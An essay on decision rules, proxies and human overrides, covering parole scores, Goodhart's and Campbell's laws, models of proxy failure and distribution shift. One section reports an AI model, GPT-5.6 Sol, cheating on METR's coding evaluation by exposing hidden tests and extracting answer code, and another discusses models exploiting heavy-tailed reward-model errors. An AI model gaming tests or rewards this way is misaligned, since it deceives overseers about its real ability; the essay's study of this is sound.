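# When Automated Decision Rules Fail, and When People Should Be Allowed to Override Them

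## Decision rules, proxies and overrides

A decision rule is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into a decision or a recommendation. Tax offices follow one when they grant a credit to everyone below an income threshold. Law schools follow one if they admit applicants on a formula of test scores and grades, and lenders, hospitals and courts use them to sort people by estimated risk. Rules range from formulas that fit on an index card to machine-learning models that few people could write out by hand. All of them rely on recorded facts, which are seldom exactly what their makers care about. When the two diverge, the rule goes wrong, and a common safeguard is to let a person override it. That person may also be biased, inconsistent or mistaken, so overrides can introduce errors of their own. Psychologists were already arguing about this trade-off in the 1940s, before computers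 were involved.

### A points score for parole

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one of the earliest rules of this kind, by Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who worked with the Illinois Parole Board in the 1920s. Burgess listed 21 factors, including the prisoner's age, the type of offence, whether he was a repeat offender and whether he had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. Of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one committed another crime. Of the 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. The gap is wide, but it compares the two ends of the scale, where any score looks its best, and Burgess already knew the men's outcomes.

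Suppose a parole board uses such a score to sort applicants by their risk of rearrest, and releases everyone with ten points or more. The decision rule is the whole procedure of asking the 21 questions, adding up the points and applying the cut-off. The target is the outcome the rule's makers care about, here whether the applicant will commit another crime. Nobody can observe that on the day of the hearing, so the board relies on the number of points as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the target.

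Whoever built the score had already made another substitution, matching the points to rearrests because many crimes leave no record. Rearrests depend on the police as well as on the person. Two men who behave identically can have different chances of rearrest if one lives on a street with more patrols. A score can therefore predict rearrest very well and still predict crime poorly.

An override is a person's decision to depart from the rule's result in a single case, as when a board member reads the file of a man with seven points and releases him anyway. Discretion is the authority to override the rule. A board can have wide discretion but hardly ever use it. Even without formal discretion, a board can sometimes get the result it wants by rescoring a doubtful item, such as whether three weeks of casual work count as having held a job. A hybrid system is one in which a rule and a person both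 affect the decision.

### Gathering facts and combining them

As Recht explains, Paul Meehl, the American psychologist whose book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) set the terms of the debate, insisted on separating the kind of data from the way of combining them. A rule is mechanical if a well-defined, step-by-step process leads from the data to the decision. The data can be anything, from hard facts such as age or length of sentence to impressions from an interview, provided someone writes them down in a form the process can use.

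A prison officer might rate each applicant's remorse from one to five, and the parole board might add that rating to the applicant's score. The rule is still mechanical, because the rating counts the same way for everyone. A board that looks only at age, sentence and prior convictions but then decides by intuition is using judgement, even though those facts are objective.

One study in Meehl's book shows why the separation matters. According to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, skilled judges read records of initial interviews and rated several fairly complex factors. A crude formula then combined their ratings to predict "movement", a rating of how far each case progressed. On the cases used to build the formula, its index correlated with the outcome at 0.62, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. On 47 new cases, which are a fairer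 test, the correlation was 0.52. The same judges also predicted the outcome directly from the same interviews, but their predictions had no validity and did not agree with one another. The judges seem to have noticed the relevant factors but been unable to combine them. The study is small, with only 47 new cases and three judges, but it does show that people who are good at noticing relevant factors are not necessarily good at weighing them.

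Someone who notices something about a case can use it in two ways. They can enter it into the rule as another input, with a weight that someone set beforehand, or they can override the rule and choose the weight themselves, on the spot, for this applicant only.

Some mechanical decision rules make no prediction. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a Pennsylvania provision under which the parole board considers offenders with maximum terms of two years or longer once they have completed half the maximum. Meehl called a rule actuarial when it rests on how often things have happened in the past, as Burgess's score did. He confined his comparison between formulas and experts to questions with a short list of possible answers; for open-ended ones he thought clinical expertise indispensable. He also assumed that the formula and the expert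 had the same data. A working parole board is often in a different position because it may have private information, meaning facts about the case that a person has and the rule lacks.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

People who distrust proxies usually cite "Goodhart's law", usually in words that Charles Goodhart did not write. Three authors made different claims, and one claim could count against a points score even if another does not.

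In the early 1970s, central banks in Britain and elsewhere began to steer by monetary aggregates, which measure the total stock of money, as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. This seemed statistically sound, since an earlier paper on British data had judged its equations accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* re-examined that conclusion in the light of newer experience. Each country tended to choose the aggregate whose relation to national income had been the most stable so far. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the monetary economist Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates the authorities had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it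 for control purposes". His conference paper is easiest to find in a later reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*.

He meant it more or less as a joke. In *Goodhart's law* he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation, with no deeper analysis. What he observed also has other possible explanations. Goodhart says the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed these relations anyway. And whichever aggregate had the steadiest record when the choice was made probably owed some of that record to luck, which would not last, so the chosen aggregates would have tended to disappoint even if nobody had put pressure on them.

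Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to the problem through evaluating social programmes. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark, and a journal published it as Campbell (1979). He claimed that the more heavily people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second effect is worse, because it harms people who may never have heard of the indicator, rather than only misleading those who read it.

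Campbell's example from policing shows both the corruption of a measure and the distortion of the work it is meant to monitor. Some jurisdictions judged their police by clearance rates, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could improve the rate by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving them. They could also bargain with a burglar caught in the act, who could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. Jerome Skolnick, whose fieldwork Campbell was drawing on, believed that many such confessions were false. A points score that counts prior offences would then include burglaries the person had not committed. Campbell fairly called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", but he did offer one comparison with something like a control. People in Chicago distrusted the voting statistics despite elaborate precautions, but trusted the census,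 which had few. His explanation was that jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

In *'Improving ratings'*, the anthropologist Strathern (1997) wrote about the auditing of British universities, where she saw the checking of performance take on "a life of its own" beyond monitoring. The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's is hers: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By "target" she means the number people must hit, as in the central banks' "monetary targets". Here, that number is called the proxy, and "target" means the outcome it stands for.

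Goodhart's claim is about a statistical relation, and it can hold even if nobody cheats. If the board starts releasing people on their points, the old relation between points and rearrest may weaken simply because the board is acting on it. Campbell's claim depends on people having something to gain. It applies most to items that somebody can change, such as attendance at prison classes, and much less to the father's nationality or the county of indictment, both of which were on Burgess's list. A prisoner cannot change either of those, though the clerk who records them could still alter the record. Strathern gives no mechanism and says without qualification that the measure stops being good, whereas Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell an effect that varies in degree.

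Taken literally, that is too strong, because a reading test that pupils have crammed for may still distinguish those who can read from those who cannot. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, point out that none of the early statements was formal and identify at least four separate mechanisms that share the name. On their account, the damage depends on selection pressure, meaning how strongly someone chooses cases or actions for a high proxy value. Campbell's graded wording fits this account best, and he seems to have been the first to state the idea, as Manheim (2018) also concludes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*.

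Proxy failure is a broader term for any case in which a proxy loses its usual relation to the target because people select on it, act on it or use it in new conditions. New conditions can cause failure without any pressure on the proxy. A score built on Illinois prisoners of the 1920s might fail in another state or decade just because the people are different. Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the cases a rule is applied to differ from the cases it was built on.

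### The broken leg

A rule can also fail in a single case even when its proxy is sound. Meehl's example, as Recht retells it, is a Professor Glotz who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays. An actuarial table therefore predicts that he will go this Friday. An observer who knows that he has just broken his leg puts the chance near zero.

The table is right about Glotz's Fridays in general, but the observer has one more fact. That fact is close to decisive and easy to verify, but too rare for any table of past Fridays to have had enough cases to include it. Nobody needs a theory of Glotz's character to see what follows from it. A broken-leg case is one with a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not take into account. For a parole board, it might be a burglar with seven points who had a stroke last month and can no longer walk or use his hands. His score would keep him in prison, but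 the board would have a clear reason to override it.

Suppose a man with 13 points strikes a board member as evasive at the hearing. She refuses to release him, though he would in fact have stayed out of trouble. This is a false exception, in which a person overrides the rule although it was right. It may have felt to her just like the case of the stroke, since both times she knew something that the score did not include. But evasiveness is probably common among people whose freedom depends on a hearing, and she has no good way of knowing how much it predicts.

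Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at noticing the unusual, but he did not think this settled the matter, because once a clinician has made a definite guess "we can check up on him actuarially", that is, count how often such guesses come true. In all but one of the 16 to 20 comparisons he had found, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Recht objects that agreeing to keep score by averages decides the contest in advance. If the future resembles the past and only the average counts, the best predictor will be a statistical rule almost by definition. This is a strong objection for anyone who thinks that one plain injustice matters more than a hit rate. It is less help to a board member who says that her exceptions are usually right, because she is also judging by an average.

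### Override, suspend or rebuild

When a rule starts to fail, the people in charge of it can override it in single cases, suspend it for all cases, or rebuild it. People arguing about discretion often treat these responses as one, although they suit different failures.

An override suits the stroke. It changes one decision and leaves the score in place for everybody else, where it may be working well.

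Suspending a score makes sense when a change affects every case at once. Suppose the police adopt a new arrest policy overnight, and nobody knows any longer what ten points imply. The board can set the score aside until it finds out. In the meantime, it will often have to fall back on the unaided judgement that the score was supposed to improve on, and apply it to everyone, including the many applicants whom the score might still have ranked correctly. Central bankers faced this choice with their monetary aggregates. "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us," said Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada, in an anecdote that Goodhart repeats.

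Rebuilding a score means changing its items, weights, cut-off or the outcome it predicts, and it suits lasting changes in circumstances. Manheim recommends setting dates in advance for reviewing any metric, since even well-designed ones tend to go wrong as systems and behaviour change. He also suggests combining several imperfect measures, which makes each harder to game, and in some cases giving up measurement altogether. Rebuilding is slow. A board that wants to know who gets rearrested within three years has to wait three years, and even then it will know only about the people it released. Seeing outcomes only for cases decided one way is known as the selective labels problem.

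Choosing the wrong remedy also does harm. If board members release every low scorer from one county because they think its police arrest people for trivial offences, they have written a second rule without testing it or telling anyone. It would be more honest to rebuild the first. Campbell observed that administrators like to be free to make exceptions, even to rules they designed themselves. Manheim adds that managers who can choose when to apply a metric may use it to mask decisions they made on other grounds. Rebuilding the score to include strokes, however, would waste effort, because there will never be enough cases to estimate a weight.

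Burgess's 68 best prospects illustrate how hard it is to override a score well. One of them committed another crime. A board member who wanted to stop him would have had to pick him out from 67 others with similarly good scores. If she had held back five men and happened to include him, four of her five overrides would have been false exceptions. No one could have learned this from the record, because men kept in prison have no chance to prove that they would have behaved. Her one correct override would not have shown that the score was faulty either, since a group with a very low risk can still contain someone who reoffends. Anyone arguing for discretion therefore has to do more than give examples of rules that went wrong, and must show that the people who would use it can tell the cases where the rule is wrong from those where they merely disagree with it.

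## Mathematical models of how a proxy parts from its target

Working out how much harm a particular proxy will do takes a model of how the proxy and the target are related. The verbal warnings of Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern don't provide one, but Manheim and Garrabrant sketch one for each of their four mechanisms. Regressional failure comes from noise in the proxy. Extremal failure occurs when scores leave the range in which anyone has checked the proxy. In causal failure, the people using the proxy break its link to the target through their own actions, and in adversarial failure someone else breaks it for their own purposes. Real cases often mix these mechanisms, and the results can range from mildly disappointing to the opposite of what the rule's makers wanted.

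Let V be the target, M the proxy and e the error, with M = V + e throughout. A positive error makes a case look better than it is.

### Noise in the proxy

Suppose a law school ranks applicants by an entrance exam. V is how well an applicant would do as a student, M is the exam result, and e is everything else that affects the result, such as a lucky choice of questions or a bad night's sleep. Let V follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. Let e be normal too, independent of V, with mean 0 and variance s². A high result then usually means that the applicant is both able and lucky, and the school should expect

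E[V | M = m] = m / (1 + s²).

This is the slope of an ordinary regression line, multiplied by m. The slope is the covariance of V and M, which is 1, divided by the variance of M, which is 1 + s². With s = 1, luck accounts for half the variance in results, so an applicant who scores 3 has an expected V of 1.5.

Now suppose the school admits only the top scorer among 1,000 applicants. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. Exam results are more spread out, with a standard deviation of √2, so the top result averages about 4.58. The top scorer's expected V is half of that, about 2.29. If the school could observe V directly, it could admit the applicant with the highest V, which averages about 3.24.

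| Applicants | Expected V of the top scorer | Expected V of the ablest applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The gap widens as the pool grows, but the top scorer's expected V also keeps rising. If the school reads 4.58 as a measure of ability, it will expect too much of the student. Admitting the top scorer is still its best choice, and it can correct its expectations by halving every score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most basic of the four mechanisms because it affects every inexact proxy.

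An exam can select able students even if its results correlate only weakly with ability among those it selects. Across all applicants, M and V correlate at 0.71. Among the top one in a thousand, the correlation is only about 0.25, because their results are all high and differ little, while their abilities still vary a good deal. Yet those students average about 2.4 on V, against 0 for the whole pool. A dean who compared only these students' exam results with their later performance might wrongly conclude that the exam had stopped working.

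### Errors with a heavy tail

These results depend on very large errors being extremely rare. Suppose the exam measures V perfectly, except that in one file in a thousand a clerk adds ten points by mistake. Across the pool, this exam correlates with V at 0.95, much better than the noisy one. Applicants who score above a cut-off of 1 have an average V of 1.5, and with a cut-off of 2 the average is 2.3. At 3 it drops to 1.9, and at 4 it is 0.13, hardly better than a lottery. Only about three applicants in 100,000 have a V above 4, so nearly everyone who scores above 4 is an ordinary applicant with a clerical error.

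The clerk's mistake has a fixed size, so a cut-off well above ten would start to find good students again, among the misrecorded files. With some kinds of error, raising the cut-off does not have this effect. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have an enormous sum, it is usually because one of them is extreme, rather than because both are fairly large.

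Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, applied this to selection by a cut-off, assuming that the error is independent of V. If the error has a slightly stronger version of the heavy-tail property and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the cut-off rises, the average V of the selected cases returns to the average of the whole pool, and the benefit of selecting disappears. If the chance of large errors instead falls off faster than any exponential, as it does for normal errors, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the selected cases grows without limit.

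Kwa and colleagues had a practical interest in language models, which developers often train on a learned score that stands in for human approval, with a penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour. This safeguard can fail when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could earn an enormous average score from outputs so rare that the penalty stays tiny, and be no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two such scoring models to see whether the danger was real. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although one model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but others may behave differently, and a light-tailed score does not guarantee a light-tailed error.

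El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that the correlation between M and V among the top scorers can become negative as the cut-off rises. They confined V to values between 0 and 1 and gave the error a heavy-tailed power-law distribution, in which the chance of an error above x shrinks like a fixed power of x. Under these assumptions, as the cut-off rises, the average V of the selected cases first climbs and then falls back to what it would be without selection.

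This happens because when a power-law error exceeds a threshold, it does so by an average amount proportional to that threshold. Suppose errors that exceed x average 1.5 times x. To reach a cut-off score of 11, a case with V = 1 needs an error of at least 10. Such errors average 15, so the average score is 16. A case with V = 0 needs an error of at least 11, and its average score is 16.5. So among the cases that reach the cut-off, those with lower V tend to score higher.

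If V also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. When V's tail is heavier, the correlation among top scorers approaches 1 as selection gets stricter, so the proxy becomes more reliable. When the error's tail is much heavier, the correlation eventually turns negative, but this can require extremely strict selection. In one example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed, the harmful range began only at a selection rate of about one in four million.

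They also draw a rule of thumb from their results. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target, it may be counterproductive to select fewer than about the top 49 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This is far too strict as general advice. The noisy exam had a correlation of only 0.71, yet the school still did best by picking the top one in a thousand. The rule suits cases where the target has an upper limit and the error has a thick tail, and people who do not know whether their proxy is such a case cannot rely on the percentages.

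### Benign, weak and strong failure

A falling correlation is therefore a poor guide to harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) also examines the average target value of the selected cases, and classifies proxies by what happens as the cut-off approaches the highest possible score.

| Outcome | Correlation of M and V among selected cases | Average V of selected cases |
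|---|---|---|
| No failure | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign failure | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak failure | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong failure | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The noisy exam is a benign failure. Selection that ends up no better than a lottery is a weak failure under this scheme, though "weak" may understate the loss to a school whose exam no longer has any benefit. The labels have also changed between papers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier used "strong" for any negative correlation among top scorers.

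Majka and El-Mhamdi's main advance is to drop the assumption that error and target are independent. They first take V and e to be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high cut-off m, the average V of the selected cases is then close to

m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the expression equals m/2, the same halving as before. Their theorem assumes that V varies more than e, but the expression is positive whenever a + c, the covariance of V and M, is positive. So if V and e are jointly normal, any proxy that correlates positively with its target in the whole pool will fail benignly at worst, regardless of how the error depends on the target.

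Strong failure can occur when the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the target, V. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example, V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors are likelier when V is small. An extreme score therefore nearly always comes from an extreme error, which tends to accompany a low V. The average V of the selected cases shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where m is the cut-off and k sets how quickly the error's tail thins out. With k = 3, doubling the cut-off cuts the average V to a quarter. A larger k means a lighter tail but a faster fall in V, so a lighter tail does not necessarily mean less harm when the error and target are dependent.

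El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an even worse example, in which the average target value of the selected cases falls without limit. The errors average zero and have the same variance for every value of V, so an ordinary check would not reveal a problem, but their tails are thickest for the worst cases. Something similar could happen to the law school if its weakest applicants were the most likely to buy a stolen exam paper.

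### Scores outside the tested range

Extremal failure can occur without noise. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The fitted relation may be too simple because the data covered only a narrow range, or the relation itself may change beyond some point.

For the first, suppose V = M − M²/20, and every score M in the data is between 0 and 2. Over that range V rises almost in a straight line, reaching 1.8 when M is 2, so an analyst would reasonably conclude that higher scores are better. But V peaks at 5 when M is 10 and falls back to 0 when M is 20. For the second, Manheim and Garrabrant use an error that takes one constant value up to a threshold and another above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. An insurer using its readings to estimate storm damage would do well for ordinary gales but badly underestimate the damage from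 the worst storms.

Both faults resemble distribution shift, except that here the selection itself introduces the unfamiliar cases. A good record on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence of how well the proxy works at the top of the scale.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a simple algorithm that recommends content to a user. They generated 100,000 settings for it and scored each on the satisfaction it was predicted to produce. Predicted and actual satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The setting with the highest predicted satisfaction was predicted to score 61,099 but actually scored 986, while the best setting would have scored 56,539. The predictions had underestimated how much the recommendations would change the user's tastes. The simulation shows that a proxy can correlate at 0.8 with its target across all the options and still lead to a terrible choice when the top-scoring option is selected,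 though El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this toy example as compelling evidence about real systems.

### Acting on the proxy

Coaching applicants to get higher exam results is an intervention, unlike selecting applicants whose results are already high. It can break the link between proxy and target even if the coach understands that link perfectly. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal failure. In economics, the Lucas critique of forecasting models is a closely related idea.

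Suppose two exams both draw on general test-taking skill, X. A pupil's result on each is X plus an independent error. If X and the errors all have variance 1, the two results correlate at 0.5. If a teacher then drills every pupil to the same high level of X, results on both exams rise, but the correlation between them falls to zero because only the errors still differ. The drilling may have been worth doing, but anyone who still uses one exam to predict which pupils will do better on the other is choosing them by random error.

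Someone can also intervene on a step between the target and the proxy, or on the proxy itself. A teacher who alters recorded grades raises M without changing V. In Manheim and Garrabrant's other example, which involves no dishonesty, an engineer puts windmills wherever a map shows strong winds. Once enough are built, the map may be out of date because the windmills slow the wind.

Selection and intervention can look the same in the data, because both leave the rule's makers with a group of high scorers. The makers can select by score if they know that high scorers tend to do well, but before intervening to raise scores, they need to know that whatever raises the score also raises the target.

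### Adversaries, and a measurement that came apart

In adversarial failure, a person with other aims exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant model Campbell's law in this way. The regulator selects cases with a high M and unintentionally also selects cases with a high error. Another party anticipates this and favours cases in which both the error and its own aim are high. Suppose a coaching firm teaches tricks that raise exam scores without adding ability, but only to the clients who pay the most. Although wealth might have nothing to do with the exam among all applicants, the firm's clients will be over-represented among those admitted, so a school that wanted ability has partly selected for wealth.

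Incentives can have a similar effect without hostile intent. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it published figures on the problem. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. The target was the ability to do such work, and the proxy was whether the model's submissions passed.

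In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes passed tasks by cheating. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would face. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating.

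| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Each of these treatments can bias the estimate of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure can understate it, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success gives finding the answer key the same credit as doing the work. Excluding the tasks where the model cheated would be fair if the remaining tasks were representative, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The law school could correct for luck by halving every result, but METR can't make a similar correction because nobody knows what the model would have done on those tasks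 without cheating.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other proxies: long-term trends, and other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation. It judged from these that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

Whether this counts as adversarial failure in the strict sense depends on whether a language model can have goals of its own. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test. The measurement problem is the same whether or not the model has such goals, because it could act on the test used to measure it.

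### Does every proxy fail under pressure?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, come close to saying that it does. They argue that training a general-purpose AI never produces exactly the model that its stated objective calls for, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search for the best settings stops early. Developers also cannot put everything they want into a formal objective, so some gap between intention and result is inevitable. They conclude that under strong optimisation, pushing the proxy up will plausibly push the target down by default. Since nobody can locate the turning point in advance, they want a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

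The conclusion does not follow from the premises, though the premises are hard to dispute. Every result of the noisy exam contains an error, yet stricter selection on it always brings further gains in the target. If the error is independent of the target and has a lighter tail, strict selection even makes the proxy more informative. The effect of strict selection depends on the distribution of large errors and how they are related to the target, and we cannot infer either from the fact that some error is inevitable.

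Maier and colleagues answer that without a mathematical description of the gap between a proxy and its target, nobody can tell a harmless gap from a ruinous one. That is a good reason to be careful when failure would be irreversible, as in the loss of control over AI systems that they have in mind. It is a much weaker reason to expect failure from a proxy whose errors people can inspect. However, the reassuring theorems do not show that a real proxy is safe either, because the independence that makes them easy to prove is often missing in practice.

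Most of the results also describe what happens as the cut-off rises without limit. A parole board with 1,000 files and a 21-point scale can't be more selective than choosing only the man with the best score, so it needs to know whether the decline would start before that point. In the example of the clerk's mistakes, the decline started at a cut-off between 2 and 3, well within reach of an ordinary admissions office. In the example with two power laws, it started at a cut-off that no parole board would ever reach.

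Every noisy proxy of the kind in the exam example fails if "failure" means only that the best scores are overestimates. But many proxies do not fail if it means that more pressure makes things worse, so anyone who claims that a particular proxy will fail in this second sense needs to state what they assume about its errors.

### What a proxy leaves out

Philosophers have asked why it would be bad to pursue a simple measure in place of what one values. C. Thi Nguyen argues that doing so distorts people's values. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that something goes wrong but finds this explanation incomplete. A proxy leaves things out by definition, and it may still be worth using when the real goal is too complicated to measure. So he asks under what conditions maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

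Neth starts from a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which several features of the world matter, the proxy measures only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. Maximising the proxy then pushes every unmeasured feature to its lowest possible level. If an unmeasured feature were still above its minimum, reducing it slightly would free resources that could be used to increase a measured feature and raise the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

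That does not yet show that anything bad has happened. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition called Compactness, which requires that, for any level of value, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. If the condition holds and some left-out feature can fall low enough, maximising the proxy can do any amount of harm. Neth objects that the feature's real minimum may not be low enough for any harm to occur. Neth also objects that Compactness rules out every measure of value that has a lower bound, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

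He illustrates the first objection with happiness x and beauty y. Their total value is x + y, neither can fall below 0, and resources limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. The best feasible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends up with x at about 4.25 and no beauty. This lowers the total from 6 if they started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 if they started with 2 of each, so in the second case the crude proxy has helped.

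Neth therefore replaces Compactness with two conditions that separate these results. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one left-out feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, as it does from both starting points. Actual Balance holds if some left-out feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance holds when the person starts with 3 of each, but not when they start with 2.

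Some omissions do not matter. If value is x + 2y and resources limit x + y to 5, maximising y alone gives the best possible result, even though it reduces x to zero. Neth also accounts for the value lost in measuring the real goal. In the happiness example, maximising the proxy yields about 2.4 less value than the best state, so finding out and pursuing what really matters is worthwhile only if doing so loses no more than that.

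His conditions are an improvement, but Actual Balance assumes much of what a critic of a particular proxy would have to prove. If we grant that losing all beauty would leave us worse off than today, and that maximising happiness will eventually destroy all beauty, there is little left to argue about. The model also assumes that someone can shift resources until none are left for the unmeasured features. An admissions office that ranks existing applicants cannot do that, at least until schools and pupils start to respond. Neth's argument applies better to a university department that counts publications, because its members can keep shifting time from careful work to writing more papers for years.

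Neth considers several remedies and finds problems with all of them. The department could change its proxy whenever the old one stops working, but to choose the ideal replacement each time, it would have to measure what it could not measure before. He finds a modest strategy more promising, which is to pursue the proxy, stop when things get worse, and look for a better one. The department then only needs to know whether its research is getting better or worse, not how good it is. Even that can be difficult, because a decline in quality may take years to show. If the department's reputation falls, its head still has to work out whether pursuing the publication count caused the decline or whether two of its best researchers happened to leave.

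## Case reports of fixed rules under changed conditions

Distribution shift occurs when a rule is applied to cases unlike those it was built on, and there are several kinds. Let x be the recorded facts about a case and y the outcome. How common each x is, P(x), and how often y follows it, P(y | x), can each change from what they were in the old data.

Suppose the police used to rearrest 20 per cent of released men with ten points on the parole score, and 50 per cent of those with five points. Then a new prison opens and sends the board mostly five-point men. The mix of cases, P(x), has changed, but both rearrest rates still hold. The score predicts each man's risk as well as before, although any overall accuracy figure from the old mix of applicants is out of date. The score becomes less trustworthy if the new men have combinations of facts that the old data hardly covered, because it is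 then extrapolating.

If the police instead double their patrols and start rearresting 30 per cent of ten-point men, the link between facts and outcome, P(y | x), changes, even though the men and their points stay the same.

Prisoners may also change their behaviour because of the rule. They may learn that having held a job is worth a point, and take one for a week before the hearing. More men then reach ten points, and ten points mean less, so both P(x) and P(y | x) change. This kind of change differs from the others in its cause, which the board may not be able to recognise from the data alone. But the cause matters for the remedy. Rebuilding the score on fresh data corrects for a new prison or patrol policy until the next such change, whereas prisoners can start adapting to a new score as soon as they hear what is in it.

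### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas made the general argument about how people respond to a rule. Governments were using statistical models fitted to past data to forecast the effects of untried policies. Lucas objected that people act on their expectations, which depend partly on the policy in force. A relation fitted under one policy therefore reflects how people responded to that policy, and may not hold under another.

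A textbook example uses inflation. Let unemployment be

u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that workers and employers expect, both in per cent. Only surprises matter. If everyone expects 2 per cent for years while actual inflation wobbles around that figure, an economist who plots the data will find the line u = 6 − 0.5π. It fits perfectly. It also implies that a government could get unemployment down to 3 per cent by running inflation at 6. But once people have come to expect 6 per cent, there is no surprise left and unemployment is back at 5. The slope of 0.5 was correct all along. The mistake was in the 6, which contained the old expectation without anyone having written it down.

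The probability of an outcome y given inputs x should be written as P(y | x, R) rather than P(y | x), where R is the decision rule in force, and old data only show this probability under the old rule. One solution is to model what stays the same when the rule changes, such as what people want and what they must give up to get it. Another is to try the new rule on a small scale, but people may have little reason to respond to a small trial, so the rule can look safer than it would be at full scale.

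The critique establishes that a relation can change when policy does, but not by how much. A relation based on a fact that nobody can alter, like the father's nationality on Burgess's list, may hardly change.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the current share of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, reports this figure with a delay of about two weeks. In the 2011–12 season, Google's estimates were more than 50 per cent too high, and at one point in the following season they were more than double the CDC's figure. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in late August 2011.

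Part of the problem came from how Google built the model. Its engineers went through 50 million search terms to find those that best matched 1,152 data points, and with so many candidates, some will match by chance. They noticed that searches about high school basketball tracked the flu, since both have a winter season, and removed such terms by hand. This correction was sensible but piecemeal. The model was still partly detecting winter, so it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came out of season.

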